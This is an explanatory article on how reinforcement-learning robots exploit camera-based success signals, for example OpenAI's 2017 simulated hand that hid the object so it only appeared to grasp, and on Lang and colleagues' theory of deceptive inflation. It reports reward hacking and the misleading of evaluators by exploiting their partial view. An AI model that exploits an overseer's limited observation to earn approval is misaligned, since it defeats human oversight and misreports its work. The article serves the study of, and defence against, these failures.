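# How robots fool camera-based success signals with occlusion and viewpoint tricks

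## Rewarding a robot from camera images

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the robot's behaviour so that high-scoring attempts become more common. When the task is to pick up a ball or open a drawer, the reward often depends on camera images. A person or a neural network judges the images, and the attempt earns reward if the task looks done. A robot can sometimes make the task look done without doing it, for instance by holding its gripper between the camera and the ball. Researchers have described such behaviour since 2017. Most of the cases come from simulation, and only some include a count of how often it happened.

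### From reward to behaviour

A policy is the learned rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a after observing s. For their robot arm, s is a camera image and a is a desired movement of the gripper. One recorded attempt at the task is a rollout. Because the policy is partly random, rollouts from the same starting position turn out differently, and training relies on that variation. The algorithm compares the rollouts' rewards, adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make the actions in higher-reward rollouts more probable, collects new rollouts with the changed policy, and repeats. The goal is the highest average total reward.

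Suppose that a policy, before any reinforcement learning, makes 100 attempts to grasp a ball. It grasps the ball 10 times, stops with the gripper in front of the ball 5 times, and visibly misses 85 times. A crude training algorithm keeps the attempts that earned reward and fits the policy to them. If only real grasps earn reward, the new policy will mostly grasp the ball. If everything that looks like a grasp on camera earns reward, the algorithm keeps 15 attempts, and the new policy grasps the ball about 67% of the time, up from 10%, and stops in front of it about 33% of the time, up from 5%. Practical algorithms take smaller steps and use graded scores, but what happens to the ball still affects the update only through the reward.

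The success signal is whatever decides from images that an attempt succeeded and so earns reward. The ground-truth outcome is what happened to the objects, measured independently of that signal. A false positive is an attempt that the success signal accepts although the robot did not do the task. The opposite error, rejecting a real success, wastes a good attempt and slows learning. A false positive does more damage because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, which is why Singh and colleagues attribute the exploitation of learned rewards to false positives.

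How much a false positive matters also depends on what the score is for. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), who surveyed roughly 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour in *No Free Checker*, point out that errors tend to average out when the score only ranks attempts that a robot produced without access to it. Training against the score, however, amounts to searching for inputs where the score is wrong, so one rare region of bad scores can make it unusable. A policy that learns to earn reward by changing what the camera shows, without completing the task, has found a perception shortcut.

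### Why the reward comes from a camera

A simulator can check success without a camera. Its physics engine stores the position of every object, so a short test, such as whether the cube is on the block, takes almost no computation. Wan and colleagues observe that such a test needs the object's pose (its position and orientation), which a physics engine provides exactly but perception can only estimate. On a real table, the cube's position has to be determined another way.

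Researchers usually add instruments to measure a robot's performance. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) lists several examples: an inertial sensor that measured the angles of a door and its handle, a motion-capture system that measured how fast a four-legged robot walked, and, for grasping, readings from the gripper's joints combined with a comparison of images with and without the grasp. Singh and colleagues also mention thermal cameras for tracking liquids. Researchers have to repeat this work for each new task, and a sensor on one laboratory door doesn't help with a door elsewhere. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls many of these solutions "manual and tedious".

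A camera works for nearly any task, and a robot that acts on images already has one, but the images still have to be turned into reward. Singh and colleagues report that a typical training run produces tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, which makes it impractical for a person to label each one. In their experiments on a physical robot, they asked the user between 25 and 75 questions per run. An automatic procedure has to judge the remaining states.

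### Four success signals

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, the success signal comes from a person who watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A program then finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and reinforcement learning runs on that function while further comparisons refine it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The person knows only what the clip shows, and in that project a simulated hand fooled the evaluators by only appearing to grasp its object.

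A success classifier is a network trained on labelled images to give the probability p that the task is done. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of p as the reward, so an image with p = 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1 and an image with p = 0.01 gets about −4.6. The policy therefore gets more reward by reaching scenes that the classifier rates highly, and it gets the same reward whether a rating of 0.9 is correct or mistaken.

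A reward based on distance to a goal image needs no labels. The user supplies a picture of the finished scene, and the reward rises as the current camera image gets closer to it. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) uses a neural network to compress both images, then measures the distance between the compressed versions. With this reward, a physical Sawyer arm learned to reach for a position in about an hour, from 10,000 samples, and to push a puck from about 25,000. Camera images were its only input from the environment.

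A reward model is a trained model whose score serves as the reward. Recent reward models take images or video of a robot and a written instruction, so a single model can score many tasks. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, among other models. Robometer receives eight frames from a rollout and returns the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame. It was trained on more than a million trajectories but still gave high scores to robots that opened the wrong drawer.

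These signals differ mainly in cost and in how closely they follow what the user wants. According to Wan and colleagues, a human verdict is the most direct reference to the intended task but is expensive to collect. They describe a learned score as cheap and able to cover every frame, but its quality depends on how well it handles scenes unlike its training data. Because human verdicts are expensive, people rarely judge more than a small sample. None of the four signals receives the ball's position.

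### What a single camera leaves out

A camera image is flat, and simple geometry determines what gets lost. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through the camera's small opening and lands on the image plane. MIT CSAIL's *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* derives the position where it lands from two similar triangles:

u = fX/Z

Here X is how far the point lies to the side of the camera's central axis, Z is its distance from the camera along that axis, f is the focal length in pixels, and u is the point's distance in pixels from the centre of the image. An object of width W facing the camera is therefore fW/Z pixels wide, so it looks half as wide at double the distance.

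In this example, the camera has a focal length of f = 600 pixels, the ball has a radius of 3 cm and is 0.9 m from the camera, and the gripper is 8 cm wide.

| Object | True width | Distance from camera | Width in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 6 cm | 0.9 m | 40 pixels |
| Gripper, held well in front of the ball | 8 cm | 0.6 m | 80 pixels |
| Gripper, at the ball's own distance | 8 cm | 0.9 m | 53 pixels |
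| A larger gripper, at the ball's own distance | 12 cm | 0.9 m | 80 pixels |

If it is tall enough, a gripper at 0.6 m and in line with the ball hides the ball completely from 30 cm away. When centred, the gripper has 20 pixels to spare on each side, so it can be 2 cm off to either side and still hide the ball. A random movement could easily put the gripper within that range.

The picture is also compatible with success, because a gripper that had closed on the ball from the camera's side would hide it too. Setting aside shadows and similar hints, the sign that something is wrong is the gripper's apparent width, which is 80 pixels instead of the 53 it would be at the ball. A judge who knows that this gripper is 8 cm wide can calculate that it is 600 × 0.08 / 80 = 0.6 m from the camera. Without knowing the width, the judge can't distinguish it from the 12 cm gripper in the last row, which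 looks just as wide but is where it should be.

A single image determines the ray on which each visible point lies, but not the point's distance along that ray, according to the University of Washington's *Geometry and Cameras*. People infer depth from cues such as shading and the known size of familiar objects. Film-makers exploit this ambiguity. In MIT CSAIL's example from *The Lord of the Rings*, the actors playing the hobbits and Gandalf are at different distances from the camera but appear to stand together and differ in size.

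### Occlusion, missing depth and look-alikes

Occlusion means that one object hides another from the camera. A robot can use it to hide evidence of failure. For example, when the gripper covers a ball, the image no longer shows whether the fingers hold anything, so the success signal has to depend on what is usually true when a gripper is in that position.

Missing depth can mislead even when the ball is fully visible. Suppose the gripper is again 0.6 m from the camera, with its fingers open 5 cm. The gap is 50 pixels wide in the image, so the 40-pixel ball fits inside it. The robot appears ready to grasp the ball, but the ball is 30 cm further from the camera and, at 6 cm across, too big for the gap. The policy exploits an alignment that exists only from the camera's position.

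A look-alike configuration resembles the goal in the image but is not the goal. The robot may do real work to produce it. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, a robot told to put a bright red cube on a wooden block could instead stack a cube of a slightly different red. The error occurs because the success signal accepts the wrong object. A second camera would expose the gripper hovering in front of the ball, but it adds little here because nothing is hidden and no distance is ambiguous.

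Occlusion and viewpoint tricks can overlap. In OpenAI's 2017 project, the hand blocked the view of the object, and the evaluators' difficulty in judging depth also helped the trick work. Distinguishing the two is useful mainly because they have different remedies.

### What counts as a documented case

A full case of a perception shortcut needs a trained policy, a reward computed from images, and an independent measurement or observation that the robot did not do the task. Many reports that sound like full cases lack one of these.

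A success signal can make mistakes even when no policy is being trained against it. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that leading multimodal models, when used to score robots, classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. This false positive is worrying, but it doesn't show whether a policy in training would find the error and repeat it.

The reward may also come from something other than images. Singh and colleagues trained a robot to drape a cloth over a box, and for comparison trained another policy with a reward based only on the gripper's position. That policy satisfied its reward by moving the gripper to the right place, but it left the box undraped. The reward was clearly badly chosen, but the policy did not exploit a camera's view.

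The independent check is the hardest part to obtain on physical robots, because researchers turned to images precisely because object positions are difficult to measure. In the puck-pushing experiment in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, the puck's true position was unavailable during training, so the published learning curve plots the image-based reward itself. The curve would have risen in the same way if the robot had cheated, though nothing suggests that it did.

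Luo and colleagues come closest to the ideal. They label every simulated rollout using joint positions and contacts recorded in the simulator, which the reward model never receives. They also train a comparison group of policies on the simulator's own record of task completion, with the same starting policy and amount of training, so a difference between the groups suggests the reward caused it. Few others have gone this far. Wan and colleagues say there has been little work on how far a robot policy can be optimised against a learned score before the score stops tracking the task. The cases described later meet the test to different degrees. Some include outcomes from hundreds of rollouts, while OpenAI's announcement of the best-known case, the grasping hand of 2017, gave it only two sentences and an animation.

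## The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

The best-known perception shortcut comes from the blog post in which OpenAI announced its method of learning from human preferences, on 13 June 2017. Under the heading "Challenges", Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray describe, with an animation, a robot that was supposed to grasp items. Instead, it put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators judged the robot from video and mistook the pose for a grasp, so training reinforced it.

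The post only outlines the method, which Christiano and colleagues explain fully in the accompanying paper. The settings below come from that paper's experiments with simulated robots. The grasping run may have used different settings, which OpenAI doesn't give.

### From a person's choices to a reward

The policy starts by acting at random. A program cuts short clips from recordings of the policy's behaviour, each 1.5 seconds long in the robotics tasks, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person can pick the left clip, pick the right clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program drops the pair from the data if the person clicks "can't tell".

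The next step fits a reward model to the stored choices. The reward model gives a number to each moment of behaviour, and a clip's score R is the sum of those numbers. To connect scores with choices, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving a ranking from pairwise contests:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between the clips' scores. Two clips with equal scores should each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

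People also make mistakes, so the researchers assume 10% of answers are random. The predicted share of votes for clip 1 is then 0.9P + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the predicted reward, while the person keeps comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour. To avoid wasting the person's time, the researchers fit three reward models to different random samples of the data. They draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need and show the person the pairs for which the three models' predictions differ most.

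### The step where the error enters

Suppose evaluators of a grasping task see three kinds of clips: the hand visibly misses the object, holds it, or hovers in front of it and hides it. They prefer a real grasp to a visible miss 90% of the time. A hover looks the same to them as a real grasp, so they also prefer it to a visible miss 90% of the time, and they split evenly between a hover and a real grasp.

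To predict a 90% share, the formula needs P = (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.9, or about 0.944, which corresponds to a lead of about 2.8. If a visible miss scores 0, the real grasp and the hover both score 2.8. These numbers are invented, but they show that the error began when a person mistook a hover for a grasp. The reward model has fitted its data correctly, and reinforcement learning will correctly maximise the resulting score.

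The 10% allowance for slips doesn't help here. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but this mistake recurs whenever the hand is in the right place on the camera's line of sight, so another thousand comparisons wouldn't correct the hover's score of 2.8.

The "can't tell" button is at best a partial safeguard. An evaluator who notices that the hand blocks the view can use it, but the pair is then dropped from the data, so hovering isn't penalised. For one of their own tasks, balancing a pendulum that could leave the screen, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a stricter rule, which was to prefer a pendulum that was visibly still up over one that was out of sight. A similar rule for grasping would favour grasps in plain view, but it would still depend on evaluators realising that they couldn't see the grasp, and OpenAI's evaluators evidently thought they could.

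Short clips may have made the judgement harder. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, and a 1.5-second clip can easily end before the hand rises, when a real grasp would lift the object and a hover would leave it on the table. The researchers had found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so they looked for the shortest length that was still efficient to judge. That seems a sensible compromise for a walking robot, which shows most of what matters in a second or two, but it suits grasping less well because the best evidence comes at the end.

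### How the reward model spreads it

Christiano and colleagues report that a person sees less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in DeepMind's companion post *Learning through human feedback*, put the share at around 0.1%. In the backflip run, the 900 pairs of clips came to 45 minutes of movement out of about 70 hours, and the reward model alone scored the rest.

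A mistaken choice therefore affects more than the clip that prompted it, because once the reward model gives a high score to a hand in one blocking position, it will tend to give high scores to similar positions in clips that no person has watched. A month after the post, Amodei described the general risk in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said that a person has no time to give feedback on every action, and that a system can fill the gaps in the wrong way.

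The reward model's input partly determines how the error spreads. In the paper's robotics tasks, people watched video, but the reward model was a small network that read numerical observations. In the Atari games, it read the screen. OpenAI doesn't say which kind of input the grasping run used. A reward model that read images would have lacked the same information as the evaluators. One that read the positions of the hand and the object could in principle have distinguished hovering from grasping, but the comparisons would not have trained it to score them differently. More precise sensors for the reward model would not have fixed the problem alone, because the labels were wrong.

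Although a grasp and a hover score equally, the policy will probably hover more often, because it collects predicted reward at every step and can reach a hover sooner. If the hand takes one second to get in front of the object and three seconds in total to close on it, then in a ten-second rollout the hover earns nine seconds of high reward and the grasp earns seven. Grasping is also riskier because an attempt can fail visibly.

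The method guards against a faulty reward model mainly by continuing to ask a person for comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, some policies for Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model had to estimate rewards in situations nobody had judged, and that its estimates can be too high. With continuing feedback, a person sees the long rallies and marks them down. Leike and colleagues conclude that a human can "spot and correct any undesired behaviours".

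OpenAI's grasping example, published a day later, contradicts that conclusion. An evaluator could approve of the hovering hand every time the program showed it. Continuing feedback corrects the reward model's guesses about the evaluator's judgement, but not errors in the judgement itself.

The way the program picks its questions could even help the error persist. Once all three reward models confidently predict that a hover beats a visible miss, their predictions for that pair no longer differ much, so the program is unlikely to show it. The questions also become less frequent during training. For the robotics tasks, the rate had halved by 2 million time steps, so a hover that appeared late would come up in fewer questions. The researchers call their selection rule crude and report that it made results worse on some tasks. It is unknown whether the rule affected the grasping run.

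### What the white lines restore

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make it easy for evaluators to estimate depth, which is otherwise ambiguous in a single image. The post doesn't explain how the lines help, but a stripe looks narrower when it is farther from the camera. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a stripe 1 cm wide takes up 10 pixels at a distance of 0.6 m and fewer than 7 at 0.9 m. Lines at fixed places in the scene also give the evaluator something to measure the hand against.

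The lines work by changing the evaluators' choices. Suppose that with the lines, evaluators prefer a real grasp to a hover 80% of the time instead of 50%. By the same formula, the real grasp now scores about 1.6 higher, so if the grasp stays at 2.8, the hover falls to 1.2. Over the ten-second rollout, this difference more than cancels the hover's two-second head start. Evaluators only need to be right often enough for the real grasp to earn more.

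However, knowing the hand's distance isn't enough to tell what its fingers are doing. A good depth cue makes it easy to catch a hand hovering 30 cm in front of the object, but the lines only make a sizeable gap visible. A hand that stops just short of the object, or touches it without closing, is at nearly the right depth and still hides the place where the fingers should meet.

In the robotics tasks, the reward model is fitted to all the comparisons collected so far, so mistaken votes for the hover from before the repair would keep influencing it until someone removed them or newer votes outweighed them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team discarded the old comparisons and started again.

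A visual aid doesn't always make a robot hand easy to judge. *ICPL* (2024) describes volunteers who compared videos of simulated hands turning an object towards a target orientation. Although the target was displayed beside the hand, people still found it hard to tell how far the object was from that orientation. The passage describing this doesn't mention a policy that exploited the difficulty, but it suggests that a visual reference helps less than one might hope when the evaluator has to estimate a precise spatial relation.

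Another remedy is to move the hand out of the camera's view. *QT-Opt* (2018), a system for learning to grasp from camera images, does this before photographing the scene after a grasp attempt. The robot then tries to drop whatever it holds into the bin, and the camera takes a second picture. If the two pictures differ by more than a threshold, the attempt earns a reward of 1. A hovering hand would earn nothing because it would have nothing to drop, so the pictures would match.

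This test also makes errors. When the researchers examined 28 apparent failures of a policy with a 96% success rate, they found that 3 were successful grasps the comparison had missed, and they suspect it can miss small objects. They checked only rejected attempts, so the check doesn't estimate how often the test wrongly reports success. But the test checks a result of grasping rather than how the grasp looks, so hiding the object during the attempt doesn't affect it. White lines are easier to add to a method that uses short clips, where there may be no final drop to photograph.

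### What is missing from the record

OpenAI doesn't report how often the hand hovered, how many training runs produced the behaviour, who the evaluators were or how many comparisons they made. It also doesn't say how the team discovered that the grasp was false, though someone must have checked another way, perhaps from a different angle or in the simulator's data.

OpenAI documents the result of the repair just as thinly. "We addressed this particular problem" implies that the lines worked, but the post includes no later test and no success rate for real grasps. OpenAI uses the same animation to illustrate both the false grasp and the white lines, so a reader can't tell whether it shows an old policy in a redrawn scene or a hand that still hovered after the lines were added.

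The paper by Christiano and colleagues is good evidence for how the method works, but it doesn't fill these gaps because it doesn't mention the simulated hand. Neither the preprint, including its appendices, nor the main text of the conference version describes a grasping robot. The eight simulated robotics tasks involve walking, hopping, swimming, balancing and reaching. The nearest to grasping is Reacher, in which an arm should bring a green dot as close as possible to a red one. The additional behaviours they taught, such as the backflip and running on one leg, don't involve grasping either.

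The post is still a first-hand account by people who worked on the method, and they had little to gain from inventing a failure of it, so it is reasonable to accept that the behaviour occurred. It is unclear how common the behaviour was and how completely the lines removed it.

### Retellings and the physical robot

The robot that appeared to grasp was almost certainly simulated, although retellings often leave the impression that a real machine fooled the people watching it. OpenAI says that it tested the method in "the simulated robotics and Atari domains", and the paper's robots all existed in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The sentence about grasping refers only to "a robot", so this is an inference, but neither the post nor the paper reports any experiment on physical hardware.

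*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. The abstract lists "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks" among the examples. That phrase isn't necessarily wrong, since "physical manipulation" can mean handling real or simulated objects. But the account in the body of the paper describes a robot with a claw hand and omits that it was simulated, so most readers will picture a machine in a laboratory.

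Dharna and colleagues' account differs from the original in other ways. They write that a person looked at the screen and judged whether the robot was holding the object, but in OpenAI's description, the person compared two clips and picked the better one. This matters because a hovering hand then only has to look better than the alternative, which early in training is usually a hand moving at random. Dharna and colleagues also say that the policy never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle objects. That is plausible, but OpenAI reports nothing about what else the hand could do.

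Their long quotation from the post also needs care, because it joins a passage about the general training procedure to the passage about grasping. In the original, the first passage uses the backflip as its example, but Dharna and colleagues omit the words "in this case, a backflip" without marking the cut, so the procedure reads as a description of the grasping run. They also omit the parenthesis about the thick white lines, which is the one concrete fact about the repair, and leave only unspecified "visual cues".

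This would matter little if the authors had obtained new information from the original team, as they did for other anecdotes. Sixteen of their 26 accounts are new, and they note in their source list where a researcher supplied new details about an already public case. For the grasping hand, they list only OpenAI's blog post.

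## Why a judge with one view rewards appearances

OpenAI described only one incident, so its post can't show whether the hovering hand was a fluke or something to expect. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason to expect it. They study partial observability, where the person judging a trained system sees only part of the scene. Their main examples involve a software assistant, and they mention the hand only in a sentence on related work, but their argument applies to the hand with little change. They support it with proofs and with experiments in toy worlds that use a simulated judge.

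### The return as the judge estimates it

The state s is everything that matters about the scene, including whether the fingers hold the ball. The observation o is what the judge receives, here the camera image. In the main theorem, each state always produces the same observation, but different states may produce identical observations, as when the hand grasps the ball and when it only hovers.

Lang and colleagues work with whole sequences of states and observations. The formulas look the same if s stands for a complete rollout and o for its video. The return G(s) is the total reward the rollout deserves by the judge's own standards. Since the judge can't see s, the judge relies on a belief B(s|o), the probability that the rollout was s given the video o. The estimated return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by that belief:

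Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

If a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, a judge who thinks there is a 70% chance that a video shows a real grasp estimates the video's return at 0.7.

The judge then compares rollouts according to the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, but using estimated returns. If P is the chance that the judge prefers rollout 1 to rollout 2, the formula also works backwards:

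log(P / (1 − P)) = Ĝ₁ − Ĝ₂

With unlimited comparisons, the training program can therefore calculate every estimated return, except for a constant added to all of them. The program is designed as if the judge saw everything, so it treats these numbers as true returns. The user wants the policy with the highest J, the average of G over the policy's rollouts. Training instead optimizes for the highest Ĵ, the average of Ĝ, and so favors the policy whose rollouts look best to the judge.

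This analysis generously assumes that the program has unlimited data, the optimiser finds the best policy, and the judge weighs probabilities sensibly. Lang and colleagues call their model of the judge optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Attempting or hovering

Suppose the robot can attempt a grasp, which succeeds half the time and otherwise visibly drops the ball. It can also hover in front of the ball, which always produces the same image as a successful grasp. The judge assigns that image a probability b of being a real grasp.

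| Policy | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the grasp | 1/2 | b/2 |
| Hover in front of the ball | 0 | b |

Hovering earns b in every rollout, while attempting a grasp earns it only in the half that end with the right image. Hovering therefore scores twice as much on average whenever b is above zero. A lenient judge with b = 0.9 gives hovering an average of 0.9 and attempting 0.45, and a strict judge with b = 0.1 gives them 0.1 and 0.05. At b = 0 both score nothing, so the reward still doesn't favor grasping.

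More skill doesn't solve the problem either. A grasp attempt that succeeds with probability p scores pb on average, so even a policy that grasps the ball 95% of the time would score higher by hovering.

The judge could instead punish hovering by counting a fake grasp as −1. The image is then worth b − (1 − b), so if b = 0.3, hovering scores −0.4, attempting a grasp scores −0.2, and staying visibly away from the ball scores 0. Training would therefore eliminate grasping along with hovering.

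An example in the appendix to Lang and colleagues' paper has the same structure. One action usually reaches a good state but sometimes fails visibly. Another always reaches a bad state that looks like the good one and so gets the same score. If that score is higher than the score for visible failure, training picks the second action, which always looks good. If it is lower, training picks visible failure. The result holds whatever rule the judge uses to choose between observations.

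The judge can score real grasps above hovers only if their images differ. Suppose a depth cue leads it to give real grasps a probability g and hovers a lower probability h. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, attempting scores pg on average and hovering scores h, so attempting wins when h is below pg. If g is 0.9 and half the attempts succeed, h has to be below 0.45. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, h has to be below 0.09. A cue such as OpenAI's white lines could therefore work for a competent policy but be too weak for one that rarely succeeds.

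A judge who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly is an exception, though one that Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. This judge gets the average right even from useless images. If the robot hovers in a share q of its rollouts and attempts a grasp in the rest, the successful-looking image appears in (1 + q)/2 of all rollouts and shows a real success in (1 − q)/2 of all rollouts. The correct b is therefore (1 − q)/(1 + q), and the average estimate is (1 − q)/2, which is the true success rate. Hovering no longer raises the average estimate because b falls as the robot hovers more. A reward model that gives each picture a fixed score doesn't make this adjustment within a round of training.

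### When suspicion does help

In one example by Lang and colleagues, suspicion is effective. A software assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install another package, CUDA, while the judge reads only the log. The assistant can install CUDA openly, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that suppresses errors. If the installation fails and the error is suppressed, the log looks as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

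A failed installation costs 5 points, and hiding it costs a further r. If the judge gives a silent log a probability p of concealing a failure, the judge deducts p(5 + r) points on average. An open failure always costs 5. When the installation is worth attempting, hiding errors therefore scores better only if

p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. In the experiments, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to installing openly where the formula predicted.

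Suspicion works here because an open installation never produces the suspicious log. A success message appears whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, and an open failure shows up as an error. In the hovering example, though, a real grasp produces the same image that the judge distrusts. Suspicion helps when the robot has a way to succeed that doesn't look like cheating. If the robot could also grasp from the side, with the ball in full view, and succeeded half the time, it would score 1/2, and a judge with b below 1/2 would favour the side grasp over hovering.

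### Deceptive inflation

Lang and colleagues divide the judge's mistakes into two kinds. A rollout's overestimation error is the amount by which its estimated return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these two errors over a policy's rollouts.

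Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if the judge overestimates it more (higher E⁺) and gives it a better score (higher Ĵ). It shows overjustification if the judge underestimates it less (lower E⁻) but it does the task worse (lower J). In an interview by Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is deceptive inflation, while taking a detour through the living room so that the parents see the broom is overjustification.

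The theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the policy that has the highest estimated return. It assumes that each state produces only one observation and that neither policy is best by both measures. The policy with the highest estimated return must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy.

The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

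E⁺ − E⁻ = Ĵ − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises Ĵ and lowers J, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side can increase only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher Ĵ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification. The published proof has one inequality backwards, but this doesn't affect the result.

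Attempting has an E⁺ of 0 and an E⁻ of (1 − b)/2, because a doubtful judge undervalues real grasps. Hovering has an E⁺ of b and an E⁻ of 0. Hovering therefore counts as deceptive inflation. Unless b is 1, it also counts as overjustification, which is odd because hovering gives the judge no information. E⁻ falls only because there are no real grasps left to undervalue. In the experiments by Lang and colleagues, a policy that skipped an installation also received both labels.

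*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result so that the effect can be measured. A worse policy can outscore a better one only if the judge's error, Ĵ − J, moves in its favour by at least as much as the true return falls. Hovering lowers the true return by 1/2 and moves the judge's error in its favour by (1 + b)/2.

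A policy can look better than it is and still be the best available, as Lang and colleagues show with a constructed example. People can also misjudge an AI system because they mispredict the later consequences of their dealings with it, which *RLHS* (2025) treats as a separate problem from having a limited view.

### Whether "deception" is the right word

Lang and colleagues base their use of "deception" on a definition by Park and colleagues, who describe it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. This doesn't require a plan, and Emmons says in the interview that the definition is intentionally "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". A robot meets it by learning through trial and error to do something that gives people worse beliefs and earns it more reward.

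Filan points out that, under this definition, whether a policy counts as deceptive depends on how badly the judge reasons. Emmons gives the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door, leading a confused owner to conclude that it has cleaned the whole house. He replies that the definition fits best when training has selected the behaviour because of the belief it causes. Filan also notes that the truly best policy might inform people unusually well, which would make an ordinary policy look deceptive by comparison. Emmons and his coauthors considered allowing any reference policy, but he says this gave too much freedom to change what the definition meant, and he believes the theorem would no longer hold.

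*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a definition of deception by Ward and colleagues that requires intent, so accidental misleading doesn't count. They say an agent intends an outcome if some alternative policy would be just as attractive were that outcome guaranteed anyway. This test concerns behaviour rather than thoughts. Hovering might meet it, because if the robot were guaranteed a favourable verdict, attempting a grasp would score just as well.

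A verdict isn't necessarily a belief, though. Most verdicts in OpenAI's method came from the reward model, with no person watching who could be deceived. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, allows that the target of deception can be an evaluation system. But it distinguishes deception, which works by manipulating beliefs, from reward hacking, where the emphasis is on the strategy used to exploit the reward. It also says that reward hacking can lead to deception.

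*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "interference" rather than "deception", because a person who knows the policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information. Hovering in front of the ball roughly fits this definition, since hovering beside it would also leave the ball untouched but wouldn't block the view. The paper also proves that an assistant that shares the person's goals must sometimes interfere, for instance to communicate something only it knows, so a blocked view doesn't prove that a policy is pursuing the wrong goal.

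For the 2017 hand, "an error in the success signal that training exploited" describes everything OpenAI reported. "Deception" implies that the policy represented what its evaluators believed, and there is no evidence that it did. The word also suggests that the fix is to change the robot's motives, when the calculation above supports changing what the judge can see. However, "error" can sound like random noise, and this mistake was systematic.

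### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

Lang and colleagues propose that training should no longer assume the judge saw everything. If the training program were given the belief B, it could search for true returns that explain the judge's choices, instead of treating the judge's estimates as the true returns.

Suppose that the program knows the judge gives the grasp-like image an 80% chance of being real. Let x be the value of a real grasp and y the value of a hover, with a visible miss worth 0. The comparisons show that the judge values the image at 0.8, so

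0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

The intended answer, x = 1 and y = 0, satisfies this equation, but so does x = 0 and y = 4, which would make hovering the goal. Further comparisons with the same image cannot rule out the second answer. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity, and show that some of the returns it permits lead to even worse policies than ignoring the problem would.

A second image can resolve the ambiguity if the judge has a different belief about it. If the judge gives a side view a 50% chance of showing a real grasp and values it at 0.5, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and the only solution to both equations is x = 1 and y = 0. In general, the ambiguity disappears when only one set of returns fits the judge's beliefs across all observations and the assumption that returns are sums of rewards for individual states. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only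 small errors in the recovered returns.

The paper reports four software tests of this, using a simulated judge whose beliefs were known exactly. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, but the paper attributes one of those successes to luck because the theory had predicted ambiguity in that test.

Real beliefs are much harder to specify. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of states. They model a belief as a list of features, each with a number for how strongly the judge believes it is present. For a grasping robot, one feature might be "the ball is held". In their example of OpenAI's hand, if an evaluator approves of a hovering hand while believing that it has grasped the ball, the program should attribute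 the approval to grasping.

Even the list of features is unknown in practice, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. Their substitute model must be able to represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true belief model allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity, it can replace the true model. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but the proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

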